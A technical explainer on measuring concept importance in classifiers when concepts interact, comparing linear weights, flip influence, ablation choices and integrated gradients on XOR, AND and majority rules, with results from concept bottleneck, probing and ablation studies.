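# Measuring which concepts a label depends on when the concepts interact: linear scores, ablation and integrated gradients on XOR, AND and majority rules

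## Concepts, labels and what it means for a concept to matter

A concept is a property of the input that a person can recognise, such as whether a restaurant review praises the food. The label is the class that a model should predict, such as the review's star rating. A concept importance measure is a number for how much a classification depends on a concept. Practitioners compute these numbers to find out what a model has learned and which concepts are worth testing in an experiment. Many common measures come from linear models, which give each concept a weight and add up the weighted concepts to make a prediction. This works as long as each concept contributes separately.

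The exclusive-or (XOR) rule is the standard case where a linear score misses a concept that matters. An XOR label is true if exactly one of two concepts is present. In a balanced XOR, all four combinations of presence and absence are equally common. Knowing one concept then doesn't help to guess the label, so a linear score gives both concepts an importance of zero. Both still matter, because changing either one always changes the label. To see this dependence, a practitioner has to examine the two concepts together, or take a non-linear model that has learned the rule and change the concepts in its input.

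### The XOR, AND and majority rules

Two other rules make useful comparisons. An AND label is true if both of two concepts are present, and a majority label is true if at least two of three are. With 1 for present or true and 0 for absent or false, the rules for two concepts are:

| A | B | A XOR B | A AND B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

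The majority rule needs eight rows:

| A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) expresses the XOR puzzle in bits. Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In a balanced XOR, A and B each share 0 bits with the label, but together they share 1 bit, which is all of the label's uncertainty. Under AND and majority rules, A alone is informative. If every row is equally common, an AND label is true in half the cases with A and in none of the cases without it, and a majority label is true in three quarters of the cases with A and in one quarter of those without it.

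A concept's flip influence is the share of inputs on which changing that concept alone changes the label. Switching A on or off changes an XOR label in every row, so A has a flip influence of 1 under XOR. It changes an AND label only where B is present, and a majority label only where B and C differ. Each condition holds in half the rows of its table, so A has a flip influence of 1/2 under both rules. XOR therefore ranks highest by flip influence, although it has the least association between a single concept and the label.

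Two concepts interact if the effect of one on the output depends on the value of the other. All three rules contain interactions, but the effect changes direction only under XOR. Switching A on has an effect of 0 or +1 under AND, depending on B, and 0 or +1 under majority, depending on B and C. Under XOR, the effect is +1 if B is absent and −1 if B is present. A linear model has a single weight for A, so it can only capture the average of these two effects, which is zero. This does not depend on any correlation between the concepts. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025), which proposes a correction for correlated features, uses the XOR of two independent, balanced features as its example of a difficulty that comes from the rule itself.

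How often real data contain an XOR rule is open to dispute. *On Explaining Confounding Bias* (2022) argues that true XORs are probably uncommon, and cites as some evidence the practical success of feature selection methods that assume there are none. That success suggests that such methods often lose little, but a method that discards every concept with no individual association with the label cannot tell which of them it should have kept.

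Whether a task contains an XOR also depends on which concepts are used to describe it. In one toy task in *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), an image belongs to class one if it contains an orange square or a blue circle but not both. A linear classifier fails when the concepts are those two shapes, but succeeds when they are "orange square and no blue circle" and "blue circle and no orange square". Changing the concepts this way is a limited remedy because it requires already knowing the rule.

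### Probes and concept-to-label models

A neural network computes its output in layers. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines activations as the numbers that each layer computes from the layer before it, starting with the input and ending with the output. To find out whether a network carries information about a concept, a researcher trains a probe. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept-based probe as a classifier that predicts a concept from another model's hidden activations. The researcher marks each input with the value of the concept, runs the inputs through the network, records the activations at a chosen layer, and fits a simple model that predicts the marks from the activations. If the probe is linear, its weights form a vector, which gives the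 concept a direction in the space of activations.

A linear model can also predict the label from the concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks of the form f(g(x)), where g maps the input to concepts such as "bone spurs" and f maps the concepts to a prediction such as the severity of arthritis. If f is linear, its weights are a natural candidate for importance scores. *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) defines the importance of a concept for a class as the absolute value of its weight. *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure* (2009) justifies reading weights as importance when the inputs are independent and coded −1 and +1, because the importance it derives for each input of a linear scorer is exactly that input's weight.

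People often confuse these two uses of a linear model, because both produce weights and both go by the name of linear analysis. XOR separates them cleanly. A probe may decode A and B from a network's activations without error, while a linear model from A and B to the label gives both a weight of zero. In the toy task with the square and the circle, a linear layer reached an accuracy of only 0.766 even when *Neural Concept Verifier* assumed a perfect detector for each concept. (No linear rule can get more than three of the four XOR rows right.)

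The label may still be linearly decodable in later layers of the network. Many classifiers end in a linear layer, and if such a network gets the XOR right, a linear probe can read the label from its last activations. A zero weight in the concept-to-label model is therefore not evidence that the network failed to learn the rule or that it does not use the concepts.

### Association, use and the effect of a change

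A practitioner first has to choose which question to answer: whether the concept is associated with the label in the data, whether the trained model uses the concept, or whether changing the concept would change the output. The answers can differ for the same concept, and each question may need a different measure.

Association is a property of the data, so a practitioner can measure it from concept values and labels alone, using correlation, mutual information or the weights of a linear label model. The practitioner still has to choose whether to take each concept alone or hold the others fixed. In *Null importance*, a study of what a score of zero means under different notions of relevance, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) use XOR to show that these two approaches can disagree even when the concepts are independent. The label always equals A when B is absent and the opposite of A when B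 is present. The data therefore contain evidence that A matters, but only a measure that conditions on B detects it. Probes also measure association, between activations and a concept.

Use is a property of the trained model. Raskutti and colleagues say that a model does not depend on a feature if any two inputs that differ only in that feature get the same output. Ablation and integrated gradients (IG) both test for this kind of dependence. Ablation replaces a concept's value with a reference value and compares the model's output before and after. IG starts from a baseline, a reference input that represents the concepts' absence, and moves in small steps to the actual input, adding up how strongly the output responds to each concept along the way. For a single input, either method gives each concept a number, called an attribution, for its part in that output.

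A concept may be associated with the label even though the model does not use it, because it closely copies another concept that the model does use. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) points out that associative measures are useful here because they can reveal information leaking into a model from a variable that the model does not directly use. A model can also use a concept that adds no information beyond the others. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of a model whose output is the average of two identical features, and so depends on both.

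Even a non-linear model may not show which concepts are used if its importance score is poor. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) reports that when XGBoost, which builds ensembles of decision trees, learned an XOR, its built-in importance score gave 1 to one concept and 0 to the other. This score credits a feature with the accuracy gained on the branches where it appears. Whichever XOR concept a tree splits on first gains no accuracy, and the split on the other concept then gains all of it, so the score depends on the order of the splits.

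The effect of a change is the result observed when somebody intervenes to alter the concept. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) introduced a data set for measuring it. Crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews so that one concept changed (food, service, ambiance or noise) while everything else stayed the same, which gave 15,089 texts in all. Five people rated each text from one to five stars. Changing the food from bad to good raised the human rating by 1.84 stars on average, and the rating predicted by a fine-tuned BERT language model by 1.90. For service the figures were 0.98 and 1.42. Abraham and colleagues consider the human and model figures well aligned. The effects are in the same order, but using the model's 1.42 as an estimate for human raters would overstate the effect of service by almost half.

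Changing a concept can change a model's output even if the model does not use that concept. Suppose that X determines M and the model uses only M. Changing X in the world also changes M, and therefore the output, but changing X while holding M fixed does not change the output. This indirect effect cannot occur in the worked examples of XOR, AND and majority, because each concept is a separate input and changing one does not change the others.

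The word "effect" can also refer to individual inputs or to a population, and the two differ for XOR. Switching A changes the label on every input. But across a balanced population, half the labels are true whether A is set to 1 everywhere or to 0 everywhere. Raskutti and colleagues define causal relevance by the distribution of the label under such settings, which makes A causally irrelevant to a balanced XOR, and one of their lemmas implies the same for randomised features. Yet their summary of simulated data sets lists XOR-type features as causally relevant, which makes sense only if the question is about individual inputs. Abraham and colleagues also ask mainly about individual inputs.

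### From the model to the world

The output may be the model's prediction or the real outcome, and ablation gives direct evidence only about the prediction. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, regard the change in a prediction when a feature is set to its baseline as inherently associational, and work out conditions under which it does identify a direct cause of the outcome. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) warns more generally that a variable relevant to a predictive model may be a cause of the target, an effect of it, or neither. Attribution scores can also understate a feature's effect on the outcome. *FADO* (2026), which trains a network to estimate the effects of interventions from tabular data, includes a small causal system in which one feature scores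 low on TreeSHAP, an attribution method for tree models, although manipulating it would have a large effect on the outcome.

Authors often slip from one question to another without saying so. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes the habit in applied research of presenting statements about a model's predictions as statements about the data. Joshi and colleagues looked for a related problem in 50 papers on the internals of models by comparing the papers' claims with what their methods could establish. They found that roughly half of 186 claims could be read as stronger than the evidence. The proportion is only approximate because the study was a pilot and depended on assigning causal meanings to verbs such as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a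 probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, so its result is a hypothesis that an intervention must then test.

### A model that has learned the rule

Ablation and IG need a function to act on. Ablation requires the output for an altered input, which may not be in the data set. IG also requires the slope of the output at points between 0 and 1, where a truth table has no entries. For XOR, one can write such a function by hand. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* gives the formula A(1 − B) + B(1 − A), which matches all four rows of the truth table and is defined everywhere in between. For less artificial problems, a practitioner has to train a model.

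That model must also have learned the rule. The least-squares linear fit to a balanced XOR outputs 1/2 for every input, so ablating either A or B changes nothing and IG returns zero for both. These results are correct for the linear model, but that model has not learned XOR.

Raskutti and colleagues simulated a data set with 18 features, of which six formed three XOR-type pairs and twelve were noise. Permutation importance, a relative of ablation that shuffles one feature's values across examples, picked out the six when applied to the true function. The researchers also tried a measure that compares a model's prediction error with and without each feature. This measure can in principle detect an XOR, but the boosted-tree ensembles behind it did not estimate the interactions accurately enough, and with 500 examples it failed to separate the six features from the noise. A practitioner who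 suspects an interaction should therefore compare the model's outputs with the labels on every combination of the concepts before ablating anything, because good overall accuracy can conceal errors on a rare combination.

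## Fitting a linear importance score, and when it misses an XOR

A linear importance score is quick to compute. The practitioner makes a table with one row per example, one column per concept and a last column for the label, then fits a linear regression by least squares. The fitted value for each example is a constant plus a weighted sum of its concepts, and least squares finds the constant and weights that minimize the average squared difference between the fitted value and the label. Each concept's weight is its score. A negative weight means that the fitted value falls when the concept is present and the other concepts are held fixed.

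For a label with two classes, many practitioners prefer logistic regression, which converts the weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Its weights are harder to interpret when some weighted sum separates the two classes without error, as one does for AND and for majority. Doubling all the weights in such a sum always improves the fit, so no finite weights fit best. Software returns finite weights only because it penalises large ones or stops early. Their size depends on the penalty and the stopping rule, so a practitioner should report both with the score.

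Two simpler scores use one concept at a time. One is the correlation between the concept and the label. The other is the class-mean difference, which is how much more common the concept is among examples with a true label than among examples with a false one. Both scores, like the weight from a regression on that concept alone, equal the covariance of concept and label divided by a scaling factor. That factor is the variance of the concept for the weight, the variance of the label for the class-mean difference, and the product of the two standard deviations for the correlation. If one of the three is zero, all of them are, so when one misses an XOR, the others do too.

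### What the weight measures

The derivation is easiest if absent and false are coded as −1, and present and true as +1. Every rule on such concepts is then a sum of products of concepts, each with its own coefficient, and there is only one such sum for each rule:

- A XOR B = −AB
- A AND B = −1/2 + A/2 + B/2 + AB/2
- Majority of A, B and C = A/2 + B/2 + C/2 − ABC/2

The product AB is +1 if A and B agree and −1 if they differ, so −AB is +1 when exactly one of the two is present. Substituting the rows of the truth tables confirms the other two lines. For a new rule, the coefficient of a product is the average, over all rows, of the label times that product.

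If the concepts are independent and each is present half the time, every product averages to zero, and any two different products are uncorrelated. The terms AB and ABC therefore don't affect the weights in a regression on single concepts, and the weight of A equals the coefficient of the term A. This is 0 for XOR and 1/2 for both AND and majority.

The same expansion gives the flip influence. The effect of A in each row is the label with A present minus the label with A absent, divided by 2. Every term without A cancels, and the other terms lose their factor of A, which leaves −B for XOR, 1/2 + B/2 for AND, and 1/2 − BC/2 for majority. The effect is +1 where adding A turns the label on, −1 where it turns the label off, and 0 where it makes no difference.

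The average effect is the coefficient of A alone, which is the regression weight. The average squared effect is the flip influence, the share of rows in which flipping A changes the label. Because the products are uncorrelated and each squares to 1, the average squared effect equals the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms containing A. XOR has one such term, with coefficient −1, so the influence is 1. AND and majority each have two such terms, with coefficients of size 1/2, so the influence is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

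| Score of concept A | XOR | AND | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression weight | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Correlation | 0 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Class-mean difference | 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Flip influence | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A concept's weight is the average of its signed effects, and its flip influence is the average of their absolute values. The two are equal for any rule in which adding a concept never turns the label off, such as AND, OR or majority, because every effect is then 0 or +1 and nothing cancels. For the rule "A, or both B and C", the weights and the influences are both 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. If a concept never turns the label on, its weight is minus its influence, so ranking concepts by the size of their weights still gives the right order.

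When concepts are balanced and independent, the size of a concept's weight cannot exceed its influence, so a linear score may understate the concept's importance but cannot exaggerate it. The understatement can distort a ranking. Under the rule "C, or exactly one of A and B", for example, each of the three concepts has an influence of 1/2, but the weights are 1/2 for C and 0 for A and B. A practitioner would see one clearly important concept and a regression that seems to work, and might not suspect that the label also depends on A and B.

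Cancellation can also be partial. If a label is true when exactly one of three concepts is present, adding A turns it on in one of the four settings of B and C, turns it off in two and has no effect in the fourth. The weight is −1/4 and the influence is 3/4. Such a weak association is easy to miss in a small sample. Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski (2026), in *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption*, used a label that followed this rule 90 per cent of the time. They compared methods for finding a variable's Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes all the others uninformative about it. A standard method, Grow and Shrink, tests one candidate at a time given those it has already found. It recovered 28 per cent of the relevant variables from 100 examples and all of them from 1,000. A version that tests each candidate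 together with up to two others recovered all of them from 100 examples.

This result is consistent with the size of the correlation between one concept and the label. With that much noise, the correlation is about −0.2, which is roughly two standard errors from zero with 100 examples and more than six with 1,000. The comparison counts only the relevant variables that each method found, not the irrelevant ones. Lee and colleagues also observed that with few examples such methods report dependencies that do not exist, so testing more combinations on a small data set can produce more false findings.

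### Fit, accuracy and the best line

A practitioner should report both the regression's weights and how well it fits, usually as R-squared, the share of the label's variance that the fit accounts for. R-squared can be calculated from the expansion, because the squared coefficients, leaving out the constant, add up to the label's variance. For AND, the single-concept terms contribute 1/2 to a variance of 3/4, so R-squared is 2/3. For majority, they contribute 3/4 to a variance of 1, so R-squared is 3/4. For XOR, they contribute nothing, so R-squared is 0.

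A linear regression can classify every row correctly and still leave a real interaction unexplained. If we round each fitted value to the nearer class, the regression classifies every AND and majority row correctly, although its R-squared is well below 1. For XOR, the fitted value is halfway between the classes in every row, so the regression does no better than guessing.

The linear rule "true if at least one concept is present" does better than that on XOR, getting three of the four rows right. Least squares and logistic regression still give zero weights, for the same reason that no linear rule gets all four rows right. In any weighted sum, the score with only A plus the score with only B equals the score with neither plus the score with both. XOR requires the first two scores to be above the threshold and the other two below it, which would make the sums unequal. A row's margin is the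 distance between its score and the threshold, counted as negative if the score is on the wrong side. The four margins always add up to zero, so a linear rule that is right on three rows is wrong on the fourth by as much as it is right on the other three combined.

In logistic regression, one large error adds more to the penalty than three correct rows with the same total margin take away. The average penalty is therefore lowest when all four margins are zero, which means zero weights. The same holds for squared error. Minimising the number of mistakes would instead give a line that gets three rows right, but its weights would not be a usable score, because four such lines do equally well, one for each row that could be the exception. A has a positive weight in two of them and a negative weight in the other two.

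### Why a rare XOR has large weights

The zero weight depends on the data as well as on the rule. Code absence as 0 and presence as 1, and let A and B be independent but not necessarily balanced. The effect of A on an XOR label is +1 where B is absent and −1 where B is present, so if q is the frequency of B, the weight of A is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q.

The weight of A is 0 when B is present in 50 per cent of examples. It is 0.8 when B is present in 10 per cent, because most examples then have no B and their label is the same as A. If B is present more than half the time, the weight of A becomes negative. The flip influence of A is 1 at every frequency of B, because switching A always changes the label. The table gives the least-squares fit when A and B are equally frequent.

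| Frequency of each concept | Weight of each concept | R-squared | Correct classifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.78 | 99% |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.40 | 94% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.08 | 84% |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |

When each concept appears in 10 per cent of examples, the linear model fits XOR better than it fits a balanced AND or majority, but it is still the wrong model. For an example with both concepts, it outputs 1.62, a confident "true", although the label is false. Only 1 per cent of examples have both concepts, so this error barely lowers the overall accuracy.

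A concept's weight depends on its partner's frequency, not its own. If A is present in half the examples and B in a tenth, A has a weight of 0.8 and B has a weight of 0, although the rule is symmetric in the two. Dropping B because its weight is 0 would remove one of the rule's two inputs.

The formula also means that resampling can change a score. Balancing a data set so that every concept is present half the time, perhaps to make the comparison fairer, changes the weights of an XOR from 0.8 to 0, even though the rule stays the same. Only imbalance gives the concepts in an XOR nonzero weights, even when they are correlated. In the −1/+1 coding, multiplying the XOR label −AB by A gives −B, which averages to zero if B is balanced. If A is balanced too, the label's covariance with A is zero, however strongly A and B are correlated.

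Linear weights are more predictable when a concept's effect never changes sign. For AND, the weight of A is the frequency of B, which is also the share of examples in which switching A would change the label. More generally, for independent concepts at any frequency, a concept's 0/1 weight is the average effect of adding it over the data. If adding the concept never turns the label off, this average equals its flip influence over the same data, even for a rare AND, where both may be small.

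An exact zero is probably rare in practice, because real concepts are seldom present in exactly half the examples. Lee and colleagues accept that exact independence between a label and a variable that directly determines it may be almost non-existent in nature. They cite mathematical results that support this, but note that the results rest on somewhat arbitrary choices about what counts as typical. Their practical concern is that a sample can show no association between a relevant variable and the label even when the process behind the data does associate them, and they construct a data set where this happens.

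In 100 examples of a balanced XOR, sampling alone typically moves each weight about 0.1 away from zero, in either direction. Interpreting a small weight therefore requires a confidence interval. Even if that interval includes zero, flipping the concept may still change the label in every example.

### Attributions computed through a linear model

One might hope to avoid the problem by using a more elaborate attribution method on the same regression. This doesn't work. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, and the slope with respect to a concept is its weight. IG adds up the slope along the path from the baseline to the input, so the result for each concept is its weight times the distance it has moved:

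attribution = weight × (value in the input − value in the baseline).

With a baseline of 0, this is weight times input. Ablating the input to 0 gives the same number, because it removes that term from the sum.

Shapley values reduce to the same formula. A concept's Shapley value is the average change in the output when the concept joins the others, taken over all the orders in which the concepts could join. In a sum, that change is the same in every order. The baseline in the formula can be a fixed value or the concept's average. Some versions instead fill in missing concepts from their correlations with those present, and these can give credit to a concept with zero weight. But when every weight is zero, as in a linear fit to a balanced XOR, the output is constant and every version returns zero.

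In logistic regression, the formula still holds exactly for the weighted sum, but it doesn't hold for the probability computed from that sum. A concept with zero weight gets a score of zero in both cases, because changing it doesn't change the output.

The rare XOR shows that a non-zero attribution can also mislead. Suppose each concept has a frequency of 10 per cent and an example contains both. IG and Shapley values with a zero baseline each give +0.8 to A and +0.8 to B, which add up with the constant of 0.02 to the linear model's output of 1.62. These attributions make it look as if A and B together make the label true, when the label is false because both are present. The error comes from the regression, since the attributions are correct for the model it produced.

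### Product terms and non-linear models

The least drastic way to let the regression represent the interaction is to add a column for the product AB. The fit is then exact, with the label equal to A + B − 2AB in 0/1 coding and −AB in −1/+1 coding. The two fits make identical predictions, but the weight of A is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. In 0/1 coding, this weight is the effect of A when B is absent, whereas in −1/+1 coding it is the effect of A averaged equally over B present and B absent. Once a regression contains products, a concept's single weight is therefore not enough to determine its importance. That requires combining all the terms in which the concept appears, as the flip influence does.

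The number of products grows quickly. Bottleneck models trained on a well-known collection of bird photographs often use 112 concepts, such as wing colour. These form 6,216 pairs and 227,920 triples, but the usual training set has only about 6,000 images. Adding every pair without a penalty or prior selection would give the regression more unknowns than examples. Pairs may also not be enough. Lee and colleagues use the parity rule, under which a label is true if an odd number of concepts is present. For three concepts, this rule is the single product ABC. With fair-coin concepts, the label is independent of each concept and each pair, so a regression that includes every pairwise product still gives all of its terms zero weight. Pairwise interaction scores, which measure pairwise products directly, have the same limit.

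A non-linear model can learn the interaction without being given a list of products. *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) probably has the clearest demonstration with trained networks. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues drew 3,000 points from a unit square. Each of the two concepts was present if its coordinate exceeded 0.5, and the label was their XOR. They then trained concept bottleneck models in which a network with two hidden layers predicted the concepts and a single linear layer predicted the label from them.

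| Model | Accuracy on the XOR label |
|---|---|
| Bottleneck with concepts rounded to 0 or 1 | 51.33% |
| Bottleneck with concept probabilities | 51.42% |
| Bottleneck with extra units that stand for no concept | 99.23% |
| Concept embedding model | 99.17% |
| Same network without concept training | 99.33% |

The bottleneck models recognised the concepts but failed at the linear step. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also scored how well each model's representation of a concept matched the true concept values, and the two models at chance level scored highest, at 99.86 and 99.92 out of 100. A line could have classified about three quarters of the points correctly, but training did not produce one. Their accuracy was 51.33 per cent, or 308 of the 600 test points, in all five training runs, so the models probably predicted one class for every point, as they would with zero weights on both concepts.

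The concept embedding model also ends in a linear layer, but it succeeds on the XOR because it represents each concept by 128 numbers instead of one. The network computes these numbers from the whole input, so those for A can carry information about B, and a weighted sum of them can express the XOR. Linear probes can recover an XOR from a network's activations in the same way. The model is more accurate, but it no longer has a single weight per concept that could serve as an importance score.

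A bottleneck model can score badly because its concepts lack information, as well as because they interact. Both causes are present in another of the data sets, where the label is true if two random vectors in the plane are less than a right angle apart, and each concept records which side of a fixed line one vector falls on. The bottleneck models scored 48 per cent there. The concepts interact, because the label depends on whether they agree. But two vectors on the same side of the line are less than a right angle apart only three times in four, so even a perfect non-linear rule on these concepts would be right in only 75 per cent of cases. The two causes can be separated by comparing the linear model with a table that predicts the most common label for each combination of concepts. If the table does much better, the concepts interact, and if it also does badly, concepts are missing.

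A third data set illustrates the opposite danger, that a linear model can succeed for the wrong reason. Its label is true if the sum of two hidden numbers is positive, and the relevant concepts are the signs of those numbers. The bottleneck model reached 77.77 per cent with concepts rounded to 0 or 1, and 98.37 per cent with concept probabilities, most likely because the probabilities also carried information about the size of each number. If so, their weights reflect more than the importance of the signs. Anyone fitting a linear score to the output of a concept detector can check for this by repeating the fit with rounded values.

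Some other non-linear methods also find the relevant concepts, but not all do. Wojtas and Chen (2020), in *Feature Importance Ranking for Deep Learning*, tested ten methods on an XOR-like task with four classes, three relevant features and seven noise features. Each class consisted of two clusters at opposite corners of a cube, so every relevant feature averaged zero in every class, and comparing class means could not identify it. With 512 training examples, six methods identified all three relevant features in all five runs. These included random forests, which average many decision trees, and the network that Wojtas and Chen proposed. The four that did not included LASSO, a linear regression that pushes small weights to exactly zero, and a method that averages a neural network's gradients over the examples. A score taken from a non-linear model can therefore still miss relevant features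 if it lets effects cancel.

A network can also learn the rule in a form that people can read. In *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) trained a network to write a short logical rule for each example and predict the label by applying that rule to the concept values. On the same XOR data set, it recovered all four rows of the truth table, such as "true if A is absent and B is present". Once simplified to true-or-false logic, the rules disagreed with the network's predictions in at most 0.02 per cent of cases. One rule for "true" requires A and the other requires its absence, so a reader can see that the effect of A reverses depending on B, which a linear model can't show with its single weight for A. Barbiero and colleagues warn that the rules may grow long if a class depends on many concepts, and that the combined list of rules may not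 match the model's reasoning exactly.

### Importance for concepts that are only correlated

Besides underrating concepts that matter, linear methods can give a high score to a concept that has no influence on the label. Suppose the label is simply A, and B has a correlation of 0.6 with A but no influence of its own. Scoring each concept separately by its correlation with the label gives B a score of 0.6. A regression on both concepts corrects this error, giving A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0. But if A is missing from the data, the regression will give B a positive weight.

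Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, measured this kind of error in trained networks. They studied linear probes, which decode each concept from a layer's activations, rather than regressions from concepts to labels. The same reasoning applies because a probe also takes one concept at a time. If a layer encodes a person's age, a probe may predict any concept that correlates with age, even if the network doesn't use that concept.

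The proposed method, ICON, considers all the concepts and the label together. It divides the variance of a layer's activations among them and reports how much remains unexplained. When two variables share some of the variance, the data alone can't determine which should get the shared part. ICON assigns it to the stronger contributor, a convention chosen to reduce false alarms.

To test ICON, Rane and colleagues generated images from a known causal process with 100 concepts, 85 of which had no influence on the image, and trained 90 networks on such images. As the correlation between an irrelevant concept and a relevant one rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that probes gave the irrelevant concept grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while the importance ICON gave it grew by a factor of at most 1.2. In the two hidden layers they examined, ICON also came closer to the true importances than seven other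 methods. Its errors were 0.34 and 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternative in each layer. For the network's output, a single number, an ordinary regression measure (the drop in R-squared when one concept is removed from the full regression) did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15. This result suggests that joint regression is adequate when there is only one output to explain and enough data. As Rane and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison somewhat favours ICON, because the true importances are shares of variance, like ICON's scores but unlike a probe's.

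The error appeared in their tests on medical images. One network was trained to classify skin lesions from photographs that did not contain a particular microscope artefact. When the researchers added the artefact to the test images and made it more common among melanomas, its share of the total importance rose to as much as 12 per cent with the probes. With ICON, it stayed below 1 per cent in the last two layers. In a network that estimates age from brain scans, probes ranked employment status as the most important concept after age, presumably because older people are more often retired. A separate statistical test found no significant evidence that the network's estimate depended on employment status once age and the other leading concepts were held fixed.

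ICON can also miss an XOR, because it measures linear relations between concepts and activations. If a layer encoded only the XOR of two balanced concepts, ICON would give both concepts an importance of zero and count the variance due to the XOR as unexplained. Rane and colleagues define the true importance of a concept as the variance in the activations that comes from changing that concept while averaging over all the others, and they don't assign variance due to interactions to any single concept. By that definition, the correct importance of each concept in a balanced XOR is zero, so their experiment on artificial images could not have revealed ICON's result as an error.

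## Removing a concept and measuring what changes

To ablate a concept, a practitioner runs the model on an example twice, first as it is and then with only that concept replaced, and subtracts the second output from the first. For a model f, an example x and a concept i,

effect of i on x = f(x) − f(x with concept i set to r),

where r is the reference value. A positive effect means that the concept's actual value gave a higher output than r would have. Averaging the effects over a data set gives one number for the concept. The whole procedure takes one run of the model per example and one more for each concept.

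The measured effect of removing a concept depends on the value that replaces it, the quantity compared before and after, and whether the effects keep their signs when averaged.

### The replacement value

The simplest replacement is zero. In the worked examples 0 means absent, so zero-ablation gives the output the model would have produced without the concept. But if absence is coded as −1 and presence as +1, zero lies halfway between them and means neither. Inside a network, zero often has no particular meaning, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) warns that there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, makes an exception for units that are 0 by default, such as the features of sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features.

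Mean ablation replaces a concept's value with its average over the data. This assumes that the model gives sensible outputs at the average, which may be a value it was never given before. In balanced data the average of A is 0.5, but the truth table only covers 0 and 1. The formulas A(1 − B) + B(1 − A) and (A − B)² agree on all four rows of XOR, but when A is set to 0.5, the first gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.25.

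Mean ablation can even produce an effect where there is none. The model B + 4A(1 − A) outputs B on every real input, because 4A(1 − A) is zero whenever A is 0 or 1. At the mean, A = 0.5, this term equals 1, so mean ablation gives A an effect of −1 on every example. Mueller repeats a geometric example from Neel Nanda, in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their mean is the centre, a combination that the network never produces.

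Resample ablation replaces a concept's value with its value from another example, so the replacement always occurs in the data. It correctly gives A no effect in the model above. The result varies with the example drawn, so practitioners average the effect over several draws. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes resample ablation as probably the most principled choice for network activations, and distinguishes averaging the effects of many values from inserting an average value, as mean ablation does. Resampling can still create unrealistic combinations. If A never occurs without B in the data, replacing B alone may produce an input unlike any the model has received.

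Both methods also depend on which examples supply the replacement. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, the methods remove only the information that varies across those examples. If all the examples contain A, both methods replace a 1 with a 1, and A appears not to matter.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can harm a model's performance. It can delete information the model needs, or insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. In an XOR example where both concepts are present, setting A to 0 gives the model a valid input, "B only", and the model confidently outputs "true". To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that keeps the ablated model's outputs as close as possible to the original outputs.

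For the XOR formula A(1 − B) + B(1 − A), the best constant to replace A with under squared error is 0.5, which gives an average loss of 1/4. Zero-ablation gives a loss of 1/2, so on Li and Janson's account half of that loss is due to spoofing. For the model B + 4A(1 − A), the best constant is 0 or 1 and the loss is zero, which is correct because the output equals B whenever A is 0 or 1.

The differences can be large in a real network. Li and Janson ablated the main components of GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences that it had to complete with the correct one of two names. For the median component, the loss under the best constant was 11.1 per cent of the loss under zero-ablation, 33.0 per cent of that under mean ablation and 17.7 per cent of that under resampling. They also compared each method's ranking of the components with that from a more careful replacement, which took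 the activations from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero-ablation, about 0.83 for the mean and for resampling, and 0.91 for the best constant. These correlations measure only agreement between methods, because the careful replacement isn't a ground truth. Still, the results suggest that the choice of zero can change which components look important, as well as how important they look.

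### Output, accuracy or loss

Comparing outputs keeps the direction of the effect. But if the output is a probability and the model is very confident, the probability may barely change even when the score behind it changes a lot. Practitioners should therefore report whether they compare probabilities or scores.

A drop in accuracy is easier to explain, but it misses every change that leaves the predicted class the same. It also depends on how often the model is right, not only on how much the model uses the concept. Suppose a model classifies 90 per cent of examples correctly, with its errors spread evenly, and an ablation flips half of its predictions. Accuracy falls to 50 per cent. If the model had been right only half the time, the same flips would have left its accuracy unchanged, although it depends on the concept just as much.

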